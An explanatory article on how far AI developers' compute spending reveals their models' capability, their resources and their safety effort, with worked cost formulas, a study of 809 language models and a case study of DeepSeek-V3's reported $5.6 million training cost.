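# AI compute spending as evidence of a developer's capability and safety effort

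## What compute spending measures and what it might show

Compute is the work that specialised chips do to train, test or run artificial intelligence models, or the chip capacity that does it. It is expensive, and spending on it is growing fast. *The finances of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

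Compute spending attracts attention partly because outsiders can see little else. Developers rarely publish how they built a model, how they divide their chips between projects, or what their unreleased systems can do, but their spending shows up in company accounts, loan documents and building permits. So analysts, investors and lawmakers treat spending as a sign of how good a developer's models are or soon will be, and sometimes of how seriously the developer takes safety.

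Compute spending may be evidence of a developer's present capability, its means or its safety effort, but a figure that supports a conclusion about one may not help with another. Present capability is what the developer's models can do now. Means are the money and chips it could use to build more capable models or to do safety work. Safety effort is the work it has done, and what it has given up, to make its systems safe. A company that signs a contract for a data centre due in 2028 has added to its means, but the contract doesn't improve its current models, and nobody can tell from it whether any of the chips will go to safety research.

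### What the chips do

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them using data. Inference is running the trained model, whether for customers or inside the company. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that developers also use compute for experiments at various scales, for synthetic data (material that models generate for other models to learn from) and for models they never release. Research compute covers these three uses plus the final training run, which produces the released version. The final run made up less than half of research compute spending at all three companies the paper examined, so a price for "training" a model can leave out most of what developing it cost.

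Inference muddies things further. A rising compute bill may mean a more ambitious research programme, or it may just mean more customers.

### How the money enters the accounts

Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A company records this spending at purchase, then expenses it over several years as depreciation. A developer that rents chips from a cloud provider records the payments as an ordinary running expense. Two developers using identical chips can therefore report very different capital expenditure if one owns its chips and the other rents them.

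Accounting rules treat a lease that covers most of an asset's useful life much like a purchase (a finance lease) and most other leases like rent (an operating lease). Meta's reported capital expenditure for 2025 includes principal payments on finance leases. How a data-centre lease is classified depends on how long the company assumes its buildings will last. Microsoft decided to extend that assumption from 15 to 25 years, which meant more of its future data-centre leases would count as operating leases. The technology news site BTW Media reports that Microsoft's expected capital expenditure for calendar 2026 dropped from roughly $190 billion to roughly $175 billion as a result. Management said the investment plans had not changed.

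Purchase commitments are contracts to buy computing capacity in future years, and may be firm, conditional or cancellable. They can be much larger than current spending. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancellable contractual commitments. It also had $182.88 billion of leases, mostly for data-centre space, that had not yet begun, according to the note *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) in its quarterly accounts. Some of those leases start as late as 2036, and none of the lease total represents computing power that Meta already had.

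A developer can also get chips that somebody else buys. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to pay for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic (the industry sizes data centres by the electrical power they draw). The borrower, an equipment company set up for this transaction, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. The $34.5 billion therefore measures capacity that Anthropic should get to use, not money it has spent or held. Adding the equipment company's purchases to Anthropic's lease payments would count the same chips twice.

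### One training run, three costs

Even if an outsider knows exactly which chips a developer used and for how long, the cost of the run is still ambiguous. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) works through this problem for models published up to the end of 2023. Its methods are still the ones to know, though its dollar amounts are out of date.

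The first estimate uses the purchase price of the training cluster, including its chips, servers and network. For GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2023, that estimate is $800 million. This is a reasonable measure of the money needed to start competing, but it far overstates the cost of one model because OpenAI still had the hardware when the training run ended.

Their preferred method charges the run only with the value that the hardware lost while the run was going on. They assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve on them in performance per dollar, a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that hardware a year old keeps about 72% of its price. With 8,760 hours in a year, the formula is:

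amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

With electricity added, GPT-4 comes out at $40 million, a twentieth of the purchase price.

The last method multiplies chip-hours by what a cloud provider would charge for them. Its estimates were, on average, about twice those based on depreciation. Cottier and colleagues expected it to overestimate costs, since large developers usually own their chips or have private deals.

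Few real bills are available to check these estimates against, but Meta's logbook for its model OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the depreciation method $700,000. Both were too low, and the depreciation method, which Cottier and colleagues preferred, was further off, though one case proves little. They say a depreciation estimate should be within a factor of three or four of the true cost for ordinary AI chips, and within a factor of five for Google's TPUs, which had no purchase price to work from because Google did not sell them at the time. The growth rate is more certain because the two methods gave similar results, 2.4-fold a year by depreciation and 2.5-fold by rental prices. From this growth they forecast that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

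None of these methods includes wages. When Cottier and colleagues added the cost of staff and experiments for four models, pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total.

Depreciation also depends heavily on a guess about how long equipment lasts. In Epoch AI's model, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, or about $8.5 billion a year when that is spread over time and running costs are added. The annual cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

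### From money to FLOP

Inferring capability from spending involves several steps. Money buys chips, the chips provide chip-hours of computing, and the arithmetic done in those hours goes into training a model that can perform tasks. The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

Spending is only a loose guide to how many chips a developer has, because developers pay different prices. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU costs Google about $5,000, and that a developer buying a chip of equal performance would pay roughly twice that. Much of the money also goes to things other than chips. In Epoch's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, servers account for only 60% of the full cost of owning and running it.

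Chips provide chip-hours for research only if they have a building and power and are not in use for other work. Their owner may use them to serve customers or rent them out. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers (those with the most capable models at the time).

For the step from chip-hours to FLOP there is a formula, which Denain and Wu use to turn a known amount of training compute into dollars:

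cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other. The term in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour, so dividing the total FLOP by it gives the chip-hours.

Two training runs that each use 10²⁶ FLOP can differ widely in cost, depending on chip utilisation and hourly price. Denain and Wu assume utilisation between 15% and 35% for most training, and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. On chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the figure for Nvidia's H800, 35% utilisation gives about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. A run then takes 80 million chip-hours and costs about $120 million at $1.50 an hour. At 15% utilisation it takes 187 million chip-hours and costs about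 $560 million at $3.00 an hour.

The same problem arises for someone who has only a dollar figure and must use the formula in reverse to estimate compute. A $300 million bill could correspond to anything from about 5 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Even that range assumes a standard kind of run. Some developers train with less precise numbers, which raises the peak speed by about half in Denain and Wu's figures. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, lowers utilisation because the chips spend much of the time running the model. Nobody outside the developers seems to know by how much. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix.

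Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a real example. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, or about $2 an hour. That cost is broadly in line with the growth that Cottier and colleagues had projected. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together, the estimates of chip hours and FLOP imply that the chips averaged 57% of the peak speed in the worked example, far above the assumed range. xAI may have used lower-precision arithmetic for part of the run, or one of the estimates may be off. These estimates are still about as good as public information on a single frontier run gets.

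### From FLOP to capability

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers who trained many models of different sizes found that prediction error falls smoothly and fairly regularly as the number of parameters and the amount of training data grow, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Increasing either one takes more compute. In the approximation that Cottier and colleagues use, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), so doubling both parameters and tokens quadruples the compute. Returns diminish, because each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute, but the improvement is predictable enough for companies to stake very large sums on it.

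The regularity holds for a given training recipe, and developers use different recipes. A developer with better data or a better design has higher compute efficiency, meaning it gets more performance from the same FLOP. Another may train on the outputs of a stronger model, a practice called distillation, and so benefit from compute that a competitor paid for. Prediction error also doesn't directly measure how useful a model is.

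Comparing FLOP with capability requires a measure of capability, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score. A single benchmark is informative only over a limited range, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's overview. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference C − D. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. Models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.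 In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164.

Ho and colleagues say that no single number captures what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. A single number can hide differences between models. Astra, for example, leads the table overall but trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A highly specialised model may score low despite being very good at its job. Developers can also train towards the tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the one-number assumption on 96 model configurations with scores on all of twelve benchmarks. One underlying factor accounted for about three quarters of what the benchmarks had in common, and the four that imitate paid work did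 not form a group of their own. Several factors still predicted those four scores slightly better than one did, at least with the statistical models that fitted best. A single number therefore seems good enough for ranking models whose scores are far apart, but unreliable for a gap of two points.

### What would make spending a good indicator

Zhu's paper deals with construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it claims to capture. A spending figure should likewise change when what it is meant to measure changes, and only then. Microsoft's $15 billion figure fails this test. Outsiders should also be able to check a spending figure, and it should be hard to manipulate.

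Spending looks most promising as an indicator of a developer's means, because those means are money and chips. Audited accounts and loan documents can be checked in a way that a chief executive's remarks cannot. Developers can still mislead with figures that may be accurate. A developer that wants to look strong can announce the total value of a ten-year contract that is mostly conditional. One that wants to look frugal, or to stay under a legal threshold, can quote only the final training run, at a low rental price.

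Safety effort is much harder to measure. None of the accounting categories above separates safety work from other work, so outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to disclose. The natural measure is a safety share, the fraction of some stated pool of compute that goes to safety work. This share can rise because the developer did more safety work, because the pool shrank, or because the developer began counting routine testing as safety work. Some of the costliest safety decisions, such as holding back a finished model, need hardly any compute.

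Anyone can run benchmarks on a released model, so compute spending is most useful as evidence about the capability of models that are unreleased or not yet built. Its value there depends on how closely capability has followed training compute in the past. This relationship can be measured, because estimates of both exist for hundreds of models.

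## A study of 809 models: how much of the difference in performance compute explains

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson measured how much of the difference in performance compute explains among 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They tried to separate the effect of compute from improvements that the whole field shares and from a developer's "secret sauce", which is whatever it can do through better data, methods or engineering that its rivals can't. If the secret sauce mattered a great deal, a developer's compute would be a poor guide to how well its models perform.

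### Scores, compute and the regression

Most of the models come from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran until March 2025. The leaderboard covered only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so Mertens and colleagues added closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from other sources. They needed a score and an estimate of training compute for each model.

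The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in academic subjects, and are adjusted so that random guessing scores 0%. The researchers calculated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They collected the token counts by hand, from developers' own pages and papers where these existed.

A percentage score has a ceiling, so they converted it to log-odds, ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), where y is the score as a fraction. On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 99% is about 4.6. The fitted equation is:

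log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The coefficient on compute means that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, by comparing later models with those released between October 2022 and September 2023. The developer effect compares each of ten major developers, and groups of larger minor ones, with a baseline group of small developers. The remainder is the part of a model's performance that the other terms don't explain. It could reflect an unusually good training recipe, a specialism that the test doesn't reward, or a mistake in the data.

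Any of these effects can be expressed as an amount of compute, by asking how much more of it would have raised the score equally:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

The effect for the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) is 0.69, which means that a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a comparable model from late 2024. The effect was already 0.70 in the middle period, so the regression shows no shared progress between the last two periods.

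Differences between developers are larger. Microsoft and Nvidia come out about 61 times as compute-efficient as the small developers in the baseline group. The gap between major developers is smaller. DeepSeek, the least efficient of the ten by this measure, is 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, so Microsoft's efficiency is about 26 times DeepSeek's.

Some of Microsoft's lead may also come from larger models that helped to make its own. Its Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic data, and Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that a small model's compute count usually leaves out the larger model that helped to make it.

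The regression is much less informative about the developers that people most want to compare. It estimates factors of roughly 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 13 for xAI, but the sample includes so few of their models that none of the three differs significantly from the baseline of small developers.

### Why compute explains both 32% and 88%

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance. Among the 122 models from major developers, it explains 45%. The developer explains another 14% to 18%, and the release period explains very little. In the full sample, 47% of the variation remains unexplained. Because the big developers also train the biggest models, the factors overlap, and there is no single correct way to divide the explained variation among them. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible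 order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

For frontier models, the study attributes 80% to 90% of performance to compute. This is compatible with the 32%, which is about why models differ from one another. The frontier figure is compute's share of a single model's score, based on how much each term in the equation contributed to it. That share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

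Both percentages depend on the amount of compute from which counting starts. The published coefficients reproduce them if that starting point is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is so little compute that the equation predicts a score near zero. In the study's data, GPT-4.5 used more than nine orders of magnitude more compute than that, and no difference in method comes close to matching the effect of such an increase. Compute can therefore explain most of the difference between a score near zero and GPT-4.5's 85%, but it can't explain why GPT-4.5 scores higher or lower than another model trained with the same amount of compute.

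The change between the two top models shows the same thing. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3. GPT-4.5 did worse than its estimated compute would suggest, which fits the account in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that many people found the model disappointing.

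### Judging one model and judging a group

If a model scores 50%, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to its log-odds, which raises its score to about 69% (1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.79)). The coefficient of 0.79 has a standard error of 0.19, so scores from 60% to 76% would be consistent with the data.

Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency between models from the same developer. After accounting for compute, period and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. A 41-fold difference adds 0.79 × log₁₀(41), or 1.27, to the log-odds of the score, which raises it from 50% to about 78%. This is a larger gain than a tenfold increase in compute would give.

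If the leftover differences in performance follow a bell curve, a model with three times the training compute of another from the same developer and period should outscore it about 70% of the time. With ten times the compute, it should do so about 87% of the time. These percentages are lower for models from different developers, because the developers' efficiency also differs by an unknown amount.

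Compute predicts differences between group averages much more reliably than differences between individual models. If ten models each used three times as much compute as ten others, their average performance should be higher about 95% of the time, as long as the differences that compute doesn't explain are independent from model to model. Averaging evens out the quirks of individual models, but not a persistent advantage in one developer's methods.

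A threefold difference in training compute is thus weak evidence about which of two named developers has the better model, while a hundredfold difference between two groups of developers is close to conclusive. The picture in late 2026 is at least consistent with this. The top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts their growth in compute spending at threefold and fourfold a year.

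### How far to trust the numbers

The compute estimates for closed models are the study's biggest weakness. For 16 models, including GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute would still account for about 2.2 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds.

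They also repeated the analysis without those 16 models and reported that compute remained the main driver of frontier performance. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model, at 10^25.8 FLOP, which looks about 18 times too high. That figure matches a calculation using all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Counting only those gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, roughly four times the figure for Llama 2 70B. Compute would then explain only about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds implied by the two models' scores. The study's table gives the rise as 2.5, although the components it lists add up to 1.2. These numbers are rough, because a proper correction would require estimating the whole regression again, but the check is much less reassuring than it seems.

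OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, during the study's first period, but the sample's best model for that period is Llama 2 70B, which was much weaker. The nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute between the two top models therefore exaggerates how fast the frontier moved.

On the leaderboard, 770 models derive from just 211 base models, so the sample represents fewer than 809 separate training runs. The researchers usually had to give a derived model the token count of its base, so hundreds of models share a compute figure but have different scores. This lowers the share of the variation that compute explains in the full sample. The 45% figure is therefore probably better for judging developers that train their own models.

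The slope also differs between smaller and larger models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median, the coefficient was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger. With a coefficient of 0.47, ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to only about 61%. Each half has just 61 models, and the lower coefficient may only reflect a shortage of hard questions on the test, but the larger half is more like today's frontier models.

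The study's reliance on one main benchmark is a limited weakness. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its capabilities index, though a high correlation is expected because the index is built from those benchmarks. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, compute's share of the performance difference at the frontier fell only from 75% to 73%. However, the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics. Outsiders can infer less from compute about more specialised skills.

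The study left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Training compute doesn't include the extra computing they use to do this. With the ten added back, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. This limits how well the results apply in 2026, because reasoning models now dominate the frontier and the sample had hardly any.

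Finally, the study uses training compute, while outsiders usually have a figure for spending. Converting spending into compute can easily introduce a fivefold uncertainty, which at the study's slope is the difference between a score of 50% and one of 63%. The regression also excludes compute used for experiments or unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the compute that five large developers use, which is closer to what an investor would want, but five developers are far too few for a regression like this one.

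### How quickly compute figures go out of date

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a compute figure becomes less informative with age. In the MIT data, the compute used in the smallest training run by a major developer that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. This may overstate the drop, because Minitron's compute figure corresponds to about 100 billion training tokens, which suggests that it leaves out the training of the larger model that Nvidia cut down to make it.

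Estimates of the annual rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which two of the 809-model study's three authors co-wrote, infers about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues' main method gives sixfold, with a range of 2 to 50. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the same analysis gives 16-fold using the median across capability levels and 60-fold using a weighted average.

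One commenter on the forum version of that post objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely determine the result. Both had a reputation for making up for poor efficiency with a lot of compute, so almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. The objection seems right if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve. The higher number is more useful for estimating how soon others will match a leading model that used compute inefficiently.

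Ho's own guess in the Epoch AI article is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about two years behind if the rate is threefold a year, and one year behind if it is tenfold.

These rates also cast doubt on how much of the frontier's recent growth came from compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2010. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, compute would account for about 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, compute's share would be 40%. Both shares are far below what the MIT comparison of Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 would suggest, most likely because that comparison overstates how fast frontier compute grew.

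One argument partly supports using compute as evidence of capability. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations to see where efficiency gains had come from. Most innovations helped only a little. The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind current language models. Its advantage grew with scale, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. They extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP, in line with the trend for notable models in 2023 but far below that year's largest training runs. At that scale, this switch and a better balance between parameters and data made up 88% of the gains they could account for.

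If efficiency gains work like this, they go mainly to developers that already have a lot of compute, and compute is a better indicator than a simple count of FLOP would suggest. The evidence is thin, though, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their own data by letting the compute coefficient change between periods. It rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

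Ho thinks better data explains much of the rest, partly because capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. For instance, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. On balance, the newer work makes compute weaker evidence of present capability, especially when comparing models of different ages.

### Whether cheaper models catch up

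If compute requirements keep falling, a developer on a small fixed budget should eventually be able to do what only the biggest spenders can do today. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) analyse when this erases the advantage of high spending. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a "meek" one, whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from better hardware and methods, so the meek developer's effective compute also grows, but more slowly.

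Whether the gap between two developers closes depends on the measure of performance. If the measure has an upper limit, as a percentage score does, the gap must eventually close because both developers approach the same limit. If it has no upper limit, and performance keeps rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute or faster, the gap never closes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure with no upper limit, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete.

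The MIT equation can illustrate both cases. Suppose one developer always trains with 100 times the compute of another, which adds 1.58 to its score in log-odds. When the smaller developer scores 50%, the larger one scores 83%. When the smaller one reaches 95%, the larger one is at 99%, and the gap has shrunk from 33 points to 4. The gap in log-odds is still 1.58, and the smaller developer's model at that point makes between four and five times as many errors. That hardly matters for a quiz, but an agent built on that model will fail far more often if it must get hundreds of steps right in a row.

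Fogelson and colleagues say their result applies to the long run. The gap can widen for years before it narrows, and a leading developer that keeps its methods secret can slow the others down. The delay currently seems fairly short in at least one important area. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model trails the best closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. High spending may therefore be good evidence that a developer is ahead now, but poor evidence that it will be the only one with a particular capability a year later.

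### Few compute figures since 2024

Repeating the MIT analysis on current models would be useful, but most of the data it needs isn't available. Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce and ask developers to publish it. The amount used after the initial training on text, including for reasoning, is especially hard to find. Even the simpler charts have this gap. Denain (2025) notes that the trends in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* leave out many of the best models, including o1, because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for them.

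The most capable models are more likely to be missing, because most of them are closed, and developers that publish parameter and token counts tend to release their models openly. Outsiders therefore know the relationship between compute and capability best for models behind the frontier, and have to extrapolate it to the companies whose spending attracts the most attention.

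## DeepSeek-V3: what a training cost of $5.6 million included

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is one of the few companies near the frontier to have published the chip-hours used to train a model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. V3 scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard benchmarks. The cost figure is probably accurate, but it covers much less than many investors assumed a month later, when they took it as a sign that the AI industry was buying far too many chips.

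### What DeepSeek counted

DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. It used 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (learning from text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension (handling longer texts) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
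| Post-training (following instructions, reasoning) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 hourly rate is an assumption, not a billed price. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu use, the same GPU hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

DeepSeek states directly below these numbers that they cover only the official training of V3. They exclude earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove or change one component to see how much it contributes.

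The $5.6 million probably also excludes the cost of training a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek used to teach V3 some of its reasoning during post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning behind R1 took about $1 million of chip time, or 500,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour. V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, so the total doesn't include the R1-series model's training unless that model was a far cheaper early version.

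### Whether the hours are plausible

Some critics suspected DeepSeek of hiding most of its chip-hours. The details it published allow a check, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That comes to about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, or 35% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which is an ordinary rate. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip has a higher peak, so Epoch AI puts the actual utilisation at 23%, which is also ordinary.

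The calculation leaves out most of V3's 671 billion parameters, which are in small sub-networks called experts. In each layer that has experts, a token passes through one that all tokens share and eight of the 256 others. The remaining experts take up memory but do no arithmetic for that token. A parameter requires about two operations when a token passes through it and about four more when training adjusts it.

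Every chip would have had to run at more than six times its 16-bit peak to reach the MIT study's much higher figure for V3 in the reported time.

Epoch AI thought the GPU hours were, if anything, high for such a model. Its explanation is that the model's experts are on different chips, so data must constantly move between them. One part of this traffic could have taken 11 days of the 55-day run if DeepSeek hadn't done it at the same time as the arithmetic and kept much of it on faster links.

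Critics also doubted the $5.6 million figure because V3 beat models that had used more compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, used about twice as much and performed clearly worse. Epoch AI attributes this to V3's better design, and possibly better data, and found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs. The training hours and token count both come from DeepSeek, so they don't prove the figure, but they are consistent with each other, and anyone can confirm the parameter count from the published model.

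### SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion

In *DeepSeek Debates*, published on 31 January 2025, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million for operating them (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The server estimate is almost 300 times the $5.6 million training cost.

SemiAnalysis based its estimate on an assumed 60,000 chips, according to *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology site heise. These were 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The server cost is about $27,000 a chip. The operating cost is almost $16,000 a chip, so it presumably covers several years.

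The evidence for the chip count is weak. Patel and colleagues introduce it with "we believe" and refer readers to a paid product for details. They are "confident" only of a much lower amount, that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The H20s, half of the total, look especially uncertain because Patel and colleagues write that DeepSeek has them on order, so some may not have arrived by then. The H100s supposedly came from the grey market, where records are scarce.

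DeepSeek also shares the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that bought the A100s in 2021 and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. The two companies use them for trading, serving customers and research, so nobody outside the companies knows how much of the $1.6 billion to assign to AI development.

### Why both figures can be right

V3's training run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. Those chips were 3.4% of the fleet that SemiAnalysis described, so the two estimates don't conflict.

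The $5.6 million is roughly what another company would pay to rent chips and repeat the training run if it already had DeepSeek's data, code and settings. The $1.6 billion is an estimate of the cost of the hardware that DeepSeek and its parent company used to find those settings and do their other work. It indicates the resources available to them, but the estimate is shaky. Buying just the training cluster would cost about $55 million at SemiAnalysis's average cost per chip.

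Neither number is the cost of developing V3, which would include experiments, abandoned designs and salaries. Patel and colleagues say that one of the model's innovations, a way to save memory called multi-head latent attention, took a team several months. If the final run made up less than half of DeepSeek's research compute spending, as final runs did at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, developing V3 took more than $11 million of compute, and the amount could be many times higher. Neither number helps in judging DeepSeek's safety effort.

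### How the markets read the small figure

V3 drew little attention outside the field when it came out in December 2024. The shock followed the release of R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is V3 with extra training in reasoning, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, according to Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?*.

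According to Patel and colleagues, people came to believe that week that DeepSeek was so efficient that the world no longer needed more compute and everyone had built too much. This reasoning mistakes the cost of one training run for the whole cost of competing. An April 2026 Business Today article still makes this mistake, attributing the $6 million to R1 and contrasting it with the billions that OpenAI has invested in its models. A fair comparison would use the cost of a single OpenAI run.

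The comparison also ignored the time between the two releases. GPT-4o was seven months old when V3 matched it, and by the estimate that Patel and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year. A much cheaper model of equal quality was therefore to be expected from some developer, although DeepSeek was the first to release one.

Lower costs don't necessarily reduce demand for chips, because customers may use more of a cheaper product and developers may spend the savings on larger models. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's models were already pushing up H100 prices. Nvidia was worth $5 trillion by April 2026, so investors who sold its shares because of the $5.6 million figure made a bad forecast.

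The figure may not have caused the whole fall. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, argues in Money.bg's *Година след фурора* that R1 shocked investors because nobody had expected a Chinese model to compete at that level. Reactions to DeepSeek's next major model, V4, were milder, which Su attributes to V4 continuing a trend people already knew about.

### Chips that outsiders can't count

SemiAnalysis had to estimate DeepSeek's hardware partly because DeepSeek published no accounts that would show it. High-Flyer provided all of DeepSeek's funding at the time, so there were no outside investors to inform. US export controls on advanced chips make Chinese developers' hardware even harder to estimate, because they push developers to get chips from sources that leave few public records.

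Chips bought before the export controls, such as High-Flyer's A100s, are easier to compare than the versions Nvidia later made for China. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The H20 has much less computing power, although its fast links and large memory make it good at running models. A total that mixes these chips is therefore a poor measure of training capacity. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but heise suspects that he was counting H100s, H800s and H20s together.

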